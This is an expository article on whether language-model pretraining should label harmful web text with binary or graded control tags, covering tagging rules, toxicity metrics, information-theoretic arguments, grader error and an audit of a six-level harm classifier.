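# Binary or Graded Harm Tags in Language Model Pretraining

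## How a harm score becomes a tag

Developers who pretrain language models on web text can delete the harmful part, or keep it and label it so that someone can later ask the finished model for harmless text. The labels can be coarse (good or bad) or graded (six levels of severity, say, or a score to two decimals). More levels could give finer control over what the model writes, or they could mostly add the grader's mistakes to the training data.

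### Next-token training and control tags

A language model assigns probabilities to text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. For each position it computes a probability for every possible next token given the tokens so far, and the probability of a whole text is the product:

$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters so that it assigns higher probability to each token that comes next in a very large corpus. This objective doesn't distinguish desirable text from undesirable text. If insults tend to follow insults in the corpus, the model learns to follow insults with more insults.

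In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) put a code before every training sequence to name its source, such as Wikipedia or product reviews. Their model learned $p(x_i\mid x_{<i},c)$, the probability of the next token given the earlier text and the code $c$. A user could also specify a rating for a generated review, so the rating was an early graded code. A control tag is any token or short string that states a property of the training text it is attached to and that a user can supply at generation time to request that property. Conditional pretraining is ordinary next-token pretraining on text that carries control tags.

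Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, give a simplified account of why supplying a tag works. Their example is a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit, but the same sum holds for harm levels $h$:

$$p(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_h p(x_t\mid x_{<t},h)\,p(h\mid x_{<t})$$

Without a tag, the model has to infer the harm level from the context, so whoever writes the prompt controls the guess. Suppose a rude prompt makes the toxic level 70% likely, and the next word is an insult with probability 0.20 in toxic text and 0.01 in harmless text. The untagged model produces an insult with probability 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.14. A harmless tag replaces the guess, and the probability falls to 0.01. In practice, a tag doesn't replace the guess this completely, because it normally sits in the same stream of tokens as the prompt. Castillo and colleagues built a separate input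 channel for their control signals so that the signals would keep their influence when the prompt conflicts with them.

### One document through the pipeline

In an invented forum post about a parking dispute, the writer calls a neighbour "a pathetic clown". A grader, which is a classifier or a language model, gives the post a harm score. The two main kinds of grader produce scores that mean different things.

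The Perspective API, Google's toxicity detector, gives a text a score between 0 and 1. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) explain in *RealToxicityPrompts* that the score is calibrated so that it can be read as the probability that the text is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. A score of 0.37 for the parking post would mean that it has a 37% chance of counting as toxic, and would indicate only indirectly how bad it is.

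A rubric grades severity instead. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, wrote one with six levels:

- 0: nothing unsafe.
- 1: mild profanity or passing references to alcohol.
- 2: minor personal insults, or mild financial, legal or medical advice without a disclaimer.
- 3: stereotypes about social groups, non-graphic sexual content or moderate violence.
- 4: slurs, extremist beliefs or encouragement of self-harm.
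- 5: violent threats, instructions for illegal acts or the exposure of private information.

The grader assigns the highest level that applies rather than adding up points. The parking post gets a 2. Maini and colleagues scored a whole corpus with both a mid-sized language model and a small trained classifier, and kept the higher of the two scores. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses a classifier from the same project and names its levels safe, minimal, mild, moderate, significant and severe.

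A rule then turns the score into a tag, which the developer attaches to the text, usually at the front. The model trains on the tag and text together, but developers differ on whether it should also learn to predict the tag. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, compute the training loss (the penalty for poor predictions) only on the document's tokens. *Introspective X Training* (2026) includes the tag in the loss during pretraining, so the model also learns which tag goes with which text.

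Most pipelines leave some text untagged because a model trained only on tagged text can do worse without a tag. Gao and colleagues drop the tags for the last 10% of training, while *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) omits them 10% of the time throughout training.

At generation time, the user puts the safest tag before the prompt. A model that has learned to predict tags may emit one partway through a text. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) prevents this in its toxicity tests by setting the probability of every tag to zero. Maini and colleagues, whose corpus has a single tag marking unsafe text, use the same tendency as a warning signal. During generation, their search procedure checks the probability of that tag as the next token after each candidate continuation and discards the half of the candidates where it is highest.

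### Four tagging rules

The rule that converts a harm score into a tag determines whether the tag is binary or graded. The parking post, which has a Perspective score of 0.37 and a rubric score of 2, gets a different tag under each of the four common rules.

| Rule | What sets the boundaries | Tag on the parking post | Distinct tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary threshold | One cut-off, here 0.5 | non-toxic | 2 |
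| Ordinal buckets | The written rubric, 0 to 5 | harm: 2 | 6 |
| Quantile buckets | Equal fifths of the ranked corpus | most toxic fifth | 5 |
| Raw-score tag | Rounding to two decimals | toxicity: 0.37 | up to 101 |

The post is correctly tagged as harmless under the binary rule and as among the worst texts in the corpus under the quantile rule. The quantile entry assumes a corpus like the one that Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) scored with Perspective in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, where 73.6% of samples fell below 0.2, fewer than 15% reached 0.35, and about 4% reached 0.5. In such a corpus, a score of 0.37 falls in the top fifth, along with scores as high as 1.0. The three lowest fifths all lie below 0.2, so three of the five tags distinguish between texts that the grader already rates as probably harmless.

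Quantile buckets are relative, so a text can change bucket when the other texts change. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) use them in *Quark*, where they sort texts by a reward score and cut the ranking into equal groups with one token each. Ordinal buckets keep their meaning from corpus to corpus, but the severe ones may hold very few documents. A raw-score tag keeps almost all the information in the score, but the model has to learn that 0.36 and 0.37 mean nearly the same thing.

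It is hard to tell from a tag's wording which rule produced it. The main numeric scheme of Prabhumoye and colleagues writes "toxicity: 0.1" on samples that score below 0.1 and "toxicity: 0.5" on samples that score 0.5 or more. It leaves samples in between untagged, including the parking post. These tags look like raw scores, but they are binary. Prabhumoye and colleagues also trained a variant with the real scores to two decimals. *Introspective X Training* uses words instead of numbers, but the words run from low to high over a five-point quality score, so its tags are ordinal buckets.

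### Granularity and span

Granularity is the number of tag values, which is two for a binary tag and six for the rubric. Span is the length of text that one tag covers. Writers use "fine" for both, but they vary independently. For toxicity, Korbak and colleagues tag every sentence but use only two tags, good and bad. Prabhumoye and colleagues tag samples of 2,000 tokens. Fan and colleagues tag whole documents, and repeat the tag on each piece when a long document is split across several training sequences.

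Span also changes the scores. The insult in the parking post sits in one sentence, which might score 0.8 on its own while the rest score close to zero. With a cut-off of 0.5, tagging each sentence gives the post one toxic tag and a dozen non-toxic ones, while tagging the whole post gives it a single non-toxic tag. Converting between the two is not easy. Prabhumoye and colleagues report that averaging the scores of a document's chunks does not give an accurate score for the document, and the small classifiers of Maini and colleagues take the maximum over chunks, so one bad passage determines the document's score. An experiment that replaces binary tags on documents with graded tags on sentences changes both the type of tag and the span, and either could cause a difference in the outcome.

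### What "finer control" can mean

People who say that graded tags give finer control may have any of four things in mind.

The simplest advantage graded tags could have over binary ones is less harmful text when the user requests the safest level. To test for it, researchers can train one model with two tags and another with six, request the safest level from each, and compare the toxicity of their outputs. The graded model can do better on this test even if its middle levels don't work.

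Reliable control over intermediate levels also requires text to score close to the level requested. A tool for writing crime fiction might need to produce violence at level 3 of the rubric and never at level 5, and it is useful only if text requested at 3 scores about 3. This match is called the calibration of control. *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2024) studies it for attributes such as anger and formality, with ten levels from 0 to 9.

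Graded tags may also let the developer choose the cut-off after training. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), researchers filtered a web corpus at toxicity thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, which kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents, and each threshold needed its own training set and model. A binary tag has the same drawback, because the developer fixes the threshold before training. With six levels in the corpus, the developer can decide later whether a 2 is acceptable. Castillo and colleagues call the general problem pre-committing, where a developer who picks a small set of signals and later needs others has to restart the whole training pipeline.

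Tags may also improve learning overall, whether or not they improve control. Gao and colleagues attach web addresses to documents mainly to see whether a model can reach the same benchmark scores with less data. Fan and colleagues use this standard to compare coarse and fine versions of an educational-quality score. They put an empty tag before each test question, so they never request a particular quality level.

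Each of these needs its own evidence. A model could write very clean text at level 0 but produce text at levels 2 and 3 that can't be told apart. Another could order all six levels correctly and still be more toxic at its safest level than a model with two tags. A model that learned faster because of its tags might still ignore a tag that a user supplies.

### Measuring toxicity

Two measures from Gehman and colleagues recur in this literature. They cut about 100,000 sentences of web text in half and used the first halves as prompts. The model under test writes 25 continuations of each prompt, at most 20 tokens long, and Perspective scores them all. With $t(y_{p,i})$ as the score of continuation $i$ of prompt $p$, and $P$ as the set of prompts:

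$$\text{expected maximum toxicity}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\max_{i\le 25}t(y_{p,i})$$

$$\text{toxicity probability}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_{i\le 25}t(y_{p,i})\ge 0.5\right]$$

Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation reaches 0.5. For two prompts whose highest scores are 0.9 and 0.3, expected maximum toxicity is 0.6 and toxicity probability is 0.5.

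Both describe the worst case, and both rise with the number of samples, as *Aya Model* (2024) points out. If each continuation independently had a 2% chance of being toxic, the toxicity probability would be about 18% with 10 continuations per prompt, the number used in *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), and about 40% with 25. Scores also depend on the prompts. Prabhumoye and colleagues use the full set, while Lu and colleagues use a selection of 10,000 non-toxic ones. Google also updates Perspective over time, so the same text can score differently in different years. Comparisons within one study are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between studies.

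Average toxicity is the mean toxicity score of all generated texts. Korbak and colleagues compute it over 4,096 texts that the model generates with no prompt beyond the good tag, and they score these texts with a different classifier, Detoxify.

These measures can show whether the safest level is safe, but they do not test calibration. To test it, Zhou and colleagues space the levels' target intensities evenly between a minimum and a maximum. They measure the gap between each level's target and the average intensity of the texts generated at that level, then average the gaps across levels. They also report how much intensity varies among texts at the same level, because the average can match the target even when most texts do not.

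The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a more general tool. It measures how far a probability distribution $p$ lies from another, $q$:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is measured in bits, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Korbak and colleagues use it to check how much tagging reduces general ability, by estimating their models' divergence from GPT-3, a much larger model. It can also compare the texts a model produces under different tags. If the texts under tag 2 and tag 3 follow the same distribution, the divergence between them is zero, and the two tags act as a single level for that model.

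## What theory says about adding levels

Probability theory alone answers part of the question. An ideal learner does at least as well with finer tags as with coarser ones, so when a real model does worse with finer tags, there are only a few possible causes. The three results below, on information, bucket shares and grader errors, are original derivations from textbook probability, not findings of a published study.

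### A fine tag contains the coarse one

Suppose a developer has a binary tag $B$ that separates scores below 0.5 from the rest, and replaces it with a six-level tag $T$ that also has a boundary at 0.5. Anyone who knows $T$ can work out $B$. The mutual information $I(X;T)$ is the average number of bits that the tag reveals about the text $X$. It splits into what the binary tag already revealed and what the extra levels add:

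$$I(X;T)=I(X;B)+I(X;T\mid B)\ \ge\ I(X;B)$$

The added term is never negative. The inequality also holds if $X$ is the true harmfulness of the text instead of the text itself, no matter how poor the grader is.

If six levels still work worse than two, and the gap isn't chance, there are three possible causes. The corpus may hold too little text at some levels. The model may not have learned the levels properly, for lack of capacity or training. Or the person requesting text may have picked the wrong level. One of these must explain why Prabhumoye and colleagues found that raw scores reduced toxicity less than two tags did.

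If the text alone determines the tag, $I(X;T)$ equals the tag's entropy, $H(T)=\sum_t p_t\log_2(1/p_t)$, where $p_t$ is the share of the corpus under tag $t$. Entropy also limits how much a tag can lower the training loss. Five equal buckets have an entropy of 2.32 bits, or about 0.001 bits per token in a 2,000-token sample. A binary tag that puts 96% of the corpus on one side has about 0.25 bits, roughly a tenth as much. Training therefore puts little pressure on a model to use any tag, especially a lopsided binary one. That pressure presumably comes from a few tokens, such as insults, where the tag changes the prediction a lot.

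### How far a request moves the output

When the text determines the tag, requesting bucket $b$ from an ideal model has the same effect as deleting every text outside $b$ and scaling up the rest. If the bucket holds a share $p_b$ of the corpus, each remaining text becomes $1/p_b$ times as likely. The KL divergence from the untagged distribution is then

$$D\big(p(x\mid b)\,\|\,p(x)\big)=\sum_{x\in b}p(x\mid b)\log_2\frac{1}{p_b}=\log_2\frac{1}{p_b}$$

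A "good" tag that covers 96% of the data moves the distribution by 0.06 bits, and the safest of five quantiles moves it by 2.32 bits. The number of tags doesn't appear in the formula. A binary scheme whose good tag covers only the safest fifth of the corpus also moves it by 2.32 bits, to the same distribution. Many comparisons of coarse and fine tags therefore change both the number of tags and the strictness of the safest one. To isolate granularity, an experimenter has to give both models the same safest bucket.

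The 0.06 bits are an average for text without a prompt. After a prompt $c$, the shift is $\log_2(1/p(b\mid c))$, so even a lenient tag can have a large effect when the prompt makes harmful text likely. If a rude prompt leaves only a 30% chance of harmless text, the shift from the good tag rises to 1.74 bits.

A larger shift can also amplify the grader's mistakes. Conditioning on the best fifth can make any kind of text up to five times as common as in the corpus, while the lenient tag can raise it by a factor of 1.04 at most. If the grader gives excellent scores to courteous medical misinformation, the strict tag may make it more common. The same trade-off led Jessica Taylor to propose quantilizers, software agents that pick at random from the top-scoring fraction of their options instead of always choosing the best one. The motive, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement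 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is that maximizing a score can produce unintended results when the score leaves out something people care about.

### One corpus under four tagging rules

The toxicity histogram from Prabhumoye and colleagues can be used to fill in these formulas. They report that 34.59% of samples score below 0.1, 73.6% below 0.2, 8.07% at or above 0.4, and 4.14% at or above 0.5. They also write that a filter at 0.35 removes between 8.07% and 14.94% of samples, so the share at or above 0.3, which has to be inferred, should be 14.94%. By subtraction, 39.01% of samples lie between 0.1 and 0.2, 11.46% between 0.2 and 0.3, 6.87% between 0.3 and 0.4, and 3.93% between 0.4 and 0.5.

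| Tagging rule | Tags | Entropy (bits) | Share under safest tag | Shift from safest tag (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, cut at 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 95.86% | 0.06 |
| Binary, cut at 0.1 | 2 | 0.93 | 34.59% | 1.53 |
| Five levels 0.1 wide, plus 0.5 and above | 6 | 2.06 | 34.59% | 1.53 |
| Five quantiles | 5 | 2.32 | 20% | 2.32 |

The second and third rows have the same safest bucket, so an ideal model would write identical text for both. The four extra tags help only someone who wants another level or wants to change the cut-off later.

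Quantiles have the highest entropy, but most of their boundaries fall in the wrong place, among low scores. The three lowest fifths lie entirely below 0.2, as does 68% of the fourth. The worst fifth starts between 0.2 and 0.3. About a quarter of it scores below 0.3, a third scores between 0.3 and 0.4, and only 21% reaches 0.5.

The guarantee that refinement loses no information doesn't apply here, because no quantile boundary falls at 0.5. A binary tag with its cut at 0.5 gives 0.25 bits about whether a sample reaches that threshold, while the sample's quantile gives only about 0.10 bits. Quantile tags therefore lose three-fifths of the binary tag's information about the most toxic samples, even though they have nine times its entropy. Entropy measures how many distinctions a tag makes, but it doesn't measure whether those distinctions are needed.

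### Grader errors turn levels into mixtures

A grader that always gives the same text the same score produces tags that are exactly right about the score and sometimes wrong about the harm. Let $h$ be the true level and $t$ the level on the tag. If errors depend only on the true level, the text under a tag follows

$$p(x\mid t)=\sum_h P(h\mid t)\,p(x\mid h)$$

A model that learns this distribution perfectly will reproduce the grader's mistakes at the rate the grader made them. *Robustness of Conditional GANs to Noisy Labels* (Thekumparampil, Khetan and colleagues, 2018) describes this effect in generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator. An ordinary network trained on randomly mislabelled images learns the corrupted distribution and produces images from classes the user didn't request. *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models* (2024) proves a similar result for diffusion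 models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. When given a noisy label, such a model steps in a direction that is a weighted average of the directions for the clean labels.

An invented grader shows what merging levels does to the mixture. The corpus has four equally common levels, and the grader confuses only neighbours:

| True level | Tagged 0 | Tagged 1 | Tagged 2 | Tagged 3 |
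|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The grader assigns the right level 70% of the time. If the developer merges levels 0 and 1 into "good" and levels 2 and 3 into "bad", accuracy rises to 90%, because confusing 0 with 1 no longer counts as an error. But the average harm of text under the safest tag rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Tag 0 covers 80% level-0 text and 20% level-1 text, while the good tag covers 50% level 0, 40% level 1 and 10% level 2. A user who wants the safest text should therefore prefer the four levels, even though the binary tag would score higher in an audit of accuracy.

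Merging two tags loses no control when both cover the same mix of true harm levels. The grader isn't distinguishing those levels, so the developer might as well pool the text. If the mixes differ, merging loses some control, and the developer has to weigh that loss against whatever the model gains from having more text per tag.

Label noise is easier to undo with fewer levels. Thekumparampil and colleagues train a generator by corrupting the labels of its output in the same way as the real labels, which requires knowing or learning the table of error rates. They show that the gap between the clean distributions can be larger than the gap between the corrupted ones, by a factor of at most the largest row sum of absolute values in the inverted table. That bound is about 3.6 for the four-level grader above and 1.25 for a binary tag with independent errors of 10% in each direction. If the table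 has no inverse, as when the grader treats two levels identically, several clean distributions fit the same noisy data, so no method can reliably recover the true one.

Grading errors make the labels for rare levels the least reliable. Suppose 4% of a corpus is truly severe, and the grader catches 90% of that text and wrongly flags 4% of everything else. Slightly more than half of the text it tags as severe is then not severe, while only about 0.4% of the remaining text is severe. This asymmetry suits a developer who only requests safe text, but it is a problem for anyone who needs calibrated control over the upper levels.

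Real graders also make systematic errors, which the simple mixture formula leaves out. If a grader always misses one kind of threat, all such threats get safe tags, and adding levels doesn't change that. These conclusions also depend on how often graders confuse neighbouring levels, which has to be measured.

### What limited data costs

The most obvious objection to more levels is that each gets less text. How much this matters depends on how much the levels share inside the model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory for Conditional Generative Modeling on Multiple Data Sources*, bound the error of a simplified next-token model that learns $K$ labelled kinds of text from $n$ examples. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound for a single shared model grows as

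$$\sqrt{\frac{L\,\big(S+D+(D+M+K)\,d_e\big)}{n}}$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $S$ the number of non-zero weights in the main network, $D$ the length of a text, $M$ the vocabulary size, $K$ the number of labels and $d_e$ the length of the vector that represents each token or label. Increasing $K$ affects the bound only because each label adds one vector. With texts of 2,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, going from two labels to six raises $D+M+K$ from 52,002 to 52,006. If the developer trained a separate model for each label, $K$ would multiply the whole numerator, and the same change would raise the bound by a factor of about 1.7.

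According to this theory, adding levels barely raises the bound on error. But the bound applies to the average error over labels, weighted by how common each label is, so the error on a rare level can be much higher. For example, the average error can be 0.02 while the error on a tag that covers 4.14% of the corpus is 0.48. The theory also assumes that some setting of the model's parameters fits the true distributions exactly, and it covers a simpler network than a modern language model.

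Wang and colleagues experimented with image models and compared joint with separate training, not coarse with fine labels. With ten classes of 1,000 images each, joint training reduced the average image-quality score from 27.46 to 25.01 (lower is better). With three classes, the score fell less, from 27.76 to 26.86. Adjacent harm levels are very similar, which should help, but a model that shares nearly everything between levels 2 and 3 may also write the same text for both.

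Evidence from image classification suggests that finer labels help only up to a point. *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023) pretrained classifiers on labels of varying fineness and tested them on a task with 11 broad classes. Error on that task fell as the pretraining labels became finer, then rose when they became too fine. Labels helped only when they separated images by features that mattered for the final task, and pretraining with a different label for every image was nearly useless. This pattern may not apply to tagged language models, because they receive labels as input, whereas the classifiers predicted them. The requirement that labels match the task probably does apply, and toxicity scores with two decimal places may not meet it.

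### When requesting a high score works

Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied the same method under the name return-conditioned supervised learning. A model trains on recorded sequences of actions, with each sequence labelled by its return, the total reward it earned. The user then requests a high return. For language, the actions are tokens and the return is a safety score for the finished text.

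Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, start from what such a model learns with unlimited data. Written for tokens, their formula is

$$p(x_i\mid x_{<i},t)=p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\,\frac{P(t\mid x_{<i},x_i)}{P(t\mid x_{<i})}$$

The model reweights each possible next token by how much that token raises the chance of ending up at level $t$. Tokens that make no difference keep their usual probability.

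They then bound how far the achieved return can fall short of the request. Let $H$ be the number of steps, $\alpha$ the smallest chance, over all starting points, that the recorded behaviour earns the requested return, and $\epsilon$ the chance that an action has an unexpected result. If the request is also reduced by whatever reward has already arrived, then

$$\text{requested return}-\text{achieved return}\ \le\ \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

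With control tags and a consistent grader, $\epsilon$ is zero because adding a given token to a text always gives the same longer text. The shortfall is then also zero for any level that occurs after every prompt, so an ideal model would match any such level when requested, including the middle ones.

The guarantee fails when scores are random, as one of the paper's examples shows. With $\epsilon=0.1$, one action always earns 0.9, and another earns 1 with a 10% chance and otherwise nothing. The data contain both equally often. A user who requests a return of exactly 1 always gets the second action, because only that action ever earned 1, but its average reward is 0.1. Similarly, asking a language model for text with the most extreme score may select text that received that score because of a grading error.

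A coarser tag would mostly avoid the trap. If one tag covers every return of 0.9 or more, the model picks the reliable action 91% of the time and gets an average return of about 0.83. But a user with fine tags could request 0.9 and get the reliable action every time. The fine tags contain all the information needed, so the loss comes from requesting the wrong tag.

Limited data adds a cost that grows as the target becomes rarer. Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound the extra shortfall by

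$$\frac{C}{\alpha}\,H^2\sqrt{2\,\ell}$$

where $\ell$ is the model's average prediction error on the training distribution, measured as a KL divergence, and $C$ limits how much more often the conditioned model reaches any situation than the data did. Here $\alpha$ is the smallest chance of the target from any point in a sequence. If it is 0.96, the factor $1/\alpha$ is about 1. If it is 0.2, the factor is 5, and if some prompts lead to the safest level only once in 200 times, it is 200. The part of the bound that depends on sample size shrinks with its fourth root, so halving $\alpha$ takes 16 times as much data to offset. Brandfonbrener and colleagues don't know whether that fourth root is the true rate. These are worst-case limits, useful for seeing which way the costs run and no guide to their size in a real model.

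They also construct a task in which only a return above $H/2$ leads the model to the better first action. Such returns occur at most once in $10^{H/2}$ sequences, which is at most one in ten billion when $H$ is 20 steps. The task is hard because a label on a whole sequence doesn't show which steps led to it. Harm tags on whole documents have the same weakness, and adding levels doesn't fix it.

Their simulations of a point moving on a plane are consistent with this. When reward faded gradually with distance from the goal, return-conditioned models learned to reach it. When a ring of penalties surrounded the goal, hardly any recorded path ended with a positive return, and the models never learned to achieve one. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that performance can follow the requested return up to about the highest value in the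 data, then drop sharply when the request goes higher. Raw-score tags allow such requests, since anyone can type "toxicity: 0.00" even if the corpus contains no such scores. A fixed list of levels prevents them, provided each level occurs often enough.

Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*, analyse a pipeline even closer to harm tagging. They train a reward model on a small labelled set, use it to score a large unlabelled set, and train a diffusion model to generate data for a given score. A user then requests a target $a$. They split the limit on the shortfall into three parts:

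- The reward model makes errors, which matter more when the target calls for data unlike the labelled examples.
- The diffusion model imitates the requested distribution imperfectly. In a simplified case this error grows in proportion to $a$ while the training data cover the target well, and with the square of $a$ beyond that. It shrinks with the sixth root of the amount of unlabelled data, so halving it takes 64 times as much.
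- Some generated samples no longer resemble real data at all, and their true reward may collapse.

In their simulation, the average reward rose almost in line with the target, then fell as the target kept rising. They also steered an existing image generator with a learned reward model. Higher targets raised the predicted reward but also widened the gap between the predicted and true rewards. A developer who checks tagged text with the same grader that wrote the tags could miss such a gap.

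*Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance* (2024) uses no separate reward model and still finds that the shortfall depends on how far the requested distribution lies from the training data. Both analyses treat the score as a continuous number, so neither compares two levels with six. They do support starting the safest level at a point that leaves plenty of text in it, rather than at an extreme.

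### Choosing the cut-off after training

A user can rebuild any coarser tag from finer ones. If $T\le k$ means that a text is at level $k$ or safer, then

$$p(x\mid T\le k)=\sum_{t\le k}P(t\mid T\le k)\,p(x\mid t)$$

Suppose a developer trained on the six levels of the histogram and later decides that any score below 0.2 is acceptable. Requesting the lowest level 47% of the time and the next one 53% of the time gives the same result as a binary tag with a cut-off at 0.2. When there is a prompt, the right proportions depend on it, and a model that has learned to predict tags can estimate them. Six levels preserve five cut-offs. Five quantiles preserve four, and in this corpus all four lie below 0.3, so a developer can't recover a cut-off at 0.5. A raw-score tag preserves every cut-off to two decimals, if the model has learned to use it.

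The reverse is impossible, because a binary cut at 0.5 gives samples that score 0.05 and 0.45 the same label.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare return-conditioning with a simpler method that imitates only the best-scoring fraction of the data. The conditioned model can be given different targets after training, while the filtered model has one fixed behaviour. The conditioned model also learns from all the data, which helps if the low-scoring examples contain something useful. But it has to learn a more complicated function, which can cancel part of the gain. This comparison only partly resembles the one between binary and graded tags, because binary tagging also keeps the low-scoring data.

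Binary tags do leave one adjustment open. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, label each action in a dataset as better or worse than average and train one model both with and without the label. At generation time they combine the two sets of predictions with a weight $w$. The equivalent for text is

$$p_w(x_i\mid x_{<i})\ \propto\ p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\left[\frac{p(x_i\mid x_{<i},\text{good})}{p(x_i\mid x_{<i})}\right]^{w}$$

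At a weight of 0 the tag has no effect, at 1 it has its ordinary effect, and higher weights exaggerate that effect. In the earlier example of a rude prompt, the chance of an insult was about 14% without a tag and 1% with the harmless tag. If we treat all other words as one group, a weight of 2 lowers that chance to about 0.06%.

Frans and colleagues point out that, in exact theory, the guidance weight has no effect when the label is a strict yes or no, because 1 and 0 stay the same when raised to any positive power. They found that changing the weight could still improve performance in practice. A further reason to expect an effect in text is that the final label is still uncertain partway through a document, so the weight acts on probabilities between 0 and 1. Guidance can make a model avoid the bad bucket more strongly, but the threshold chosen before training still defines that bucket,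 and no choice of weight can target text that scores about 0.3.

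## How well graders tell harm levels apart

Real graders sometimes put harmless text at the top of the scale, unlike the four-level grader in the earlier example, which only confused neighbouring levels. The best evidence concerns the 0–5 classifier that Maini and colleagues built and released, because they compared it with one language model and a later project checked it against another.

### Building the 0–5 grader

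Each level of the rubric mixes several kinds of content. Level 2 covers personal insults as well as brief mentions of political beliefs, and level 4 covers slurs, conspiracy theories and dangerous medical advice. In a worked example in the scoring prompt, a sentence proposing to overthrow a corrupt government gets a 4.

Maini and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to score a sample of FineWeb, a filtered web corpus, on this rubric and give a short reason for each score. They report 10,000 labelled training texts, though their appendix describes a larger mixture of 30,000 texts from FineWeb and 9,000 from more toxic sources, including the message board 4chan. They used these texts to train embedding models, small networks that turn a text into a list of numbers, to predict the harm level.

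Treating the six levels as separate classes worked better than predicting a number and rounding it. But the usual training loss for separate classes does not depend on their order, so it penalizes mistaking a 0 for a 5 no more than mistaking it for a 1.

Several design choices push the scores up. Because most web text scores 0, Maini and colleagues multiplied the loss on all other texts by 100 when they trained the larger embedding models. Training therefore penalized missing a harmful text far more than a false alarm. Scoring a document by its worst chunk adds more false alarms. If each chunk had a 2% chance of a false alarm, a harmless document of ten chunks would have an 18% chance.

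Keeping the higher of two graders' scores has a similar effect. Suppose each grader independently scores one level too high 20% of the time and one level too low 20% of the time. Neither is biased on average, but the higher of their two scores is too high 36% of the time and too low only 4%. Maini and colleagues accepted this because they mainly wanted to keep harmful text out of their safe training set.

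### Agreement with GPT-4o-mini

The graders were tested on held-out web text that GPT-4o-mini had labelled. Recall at a cut-off is the share of texts labelled at or above that level that the grader also places at or above it. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of texts a grader puts in a class that belong in it. The F1 below is an average over the six levels, so a rare level counts as much as level 0.

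| Grader | F1 over six levels | Recall, cut at 1 | Recall, cut at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller embedding model (gte-base) | 0.41 | 77% | 68% |
| Larger embedding model (gte-large) | 0.45 | 89% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0.35 | 89% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.33 | 90% | 78% |
| Higher of gte-base and Qwen | 0.36 | 95% | 75% |
| Llama Guard, a binary safety classifier | – | 10% | 26% |
| Profanity checker | – | 3% | 9% |

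No grader reached an F1 of 0.5. Taking the higher of two scores gave the best recall at the lower cut-off, but it was worse than gte-base alone at telling the six levels apart. Maini and colleagues report that this rule over-scores texts whose level is 0. They also note that other uses may need a grader with a better F1, and graded control tags are probably one of them.

A grader that gave every text a 5 would have a recall of 100%, so high recall can reflect over-scoring. Llama 3.1-8B has the highest recall at the cut-off of 3 but the lowest F1. During development, the Llama models often gave a 4 or 5 to texts that both GPT-4o-mini and human reviewers scored 0. One of these texts, an article about motorised sunglasses that opened with a joke about the sun, got a 4 for self-harm and radiation exposure.

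The comparison gives no precision at either cut-off. Its recall figures at level 3 appear to be based on 151 texts, which would make each uncertain by about four percentage points. All these numbers measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini, which also makes mistakes.

### An audit of the flagged documents

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* used only the larger embedding model, so the rule of taking the higher of two graders' scores did not apply. The classifier scored documents from Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then re-graded 975 documents that had scored 5 and 1,000 that had scored 3 or 4.

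| Classifier's level | Share of documents | Lower on re-grading |
|---|---|---|
| 0, safe | 77.4% | not audited |
| 1, minimal | 9.7% | not audited |
| 2, mild | 8.2% | not audited |
| 3, moderate | 2.7% | 85% |
| 4, significant | 1.0% | 98% |
| 5, severe | 1.0% | 97% |

Of the documents originally graded 5, Claude gave only 2.7% (about 26) a 5 and gave 61% a 0 or 1. Typical false alarms were web domain registration records, piracy keywords, search-engine spam, chemical safety data sheets and source code. The rubric may explain some of these, because exposing private information counts as level 5 and domain records can list names and addresses.

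The harmful-or-not cut at 3 also did poorly, although the audit gives no single figure for it. Any predicted 3 that Claude graded lower fell below the cut, so at most 15% of the predicted 3s were harmful by Claude's grading. At most 39% of the predicted 5s were harmful, since Claude graded 61% of them 0 or 1. Even if every predicted 4 stayed at 3 or above, no more than about 38% of all flagged documents would count as harmful. The project deliberately chose a low cut because it attached a short moral comment to each flagged document. A false alarm only added a comment to harmless text, while a missed document might get no comment.

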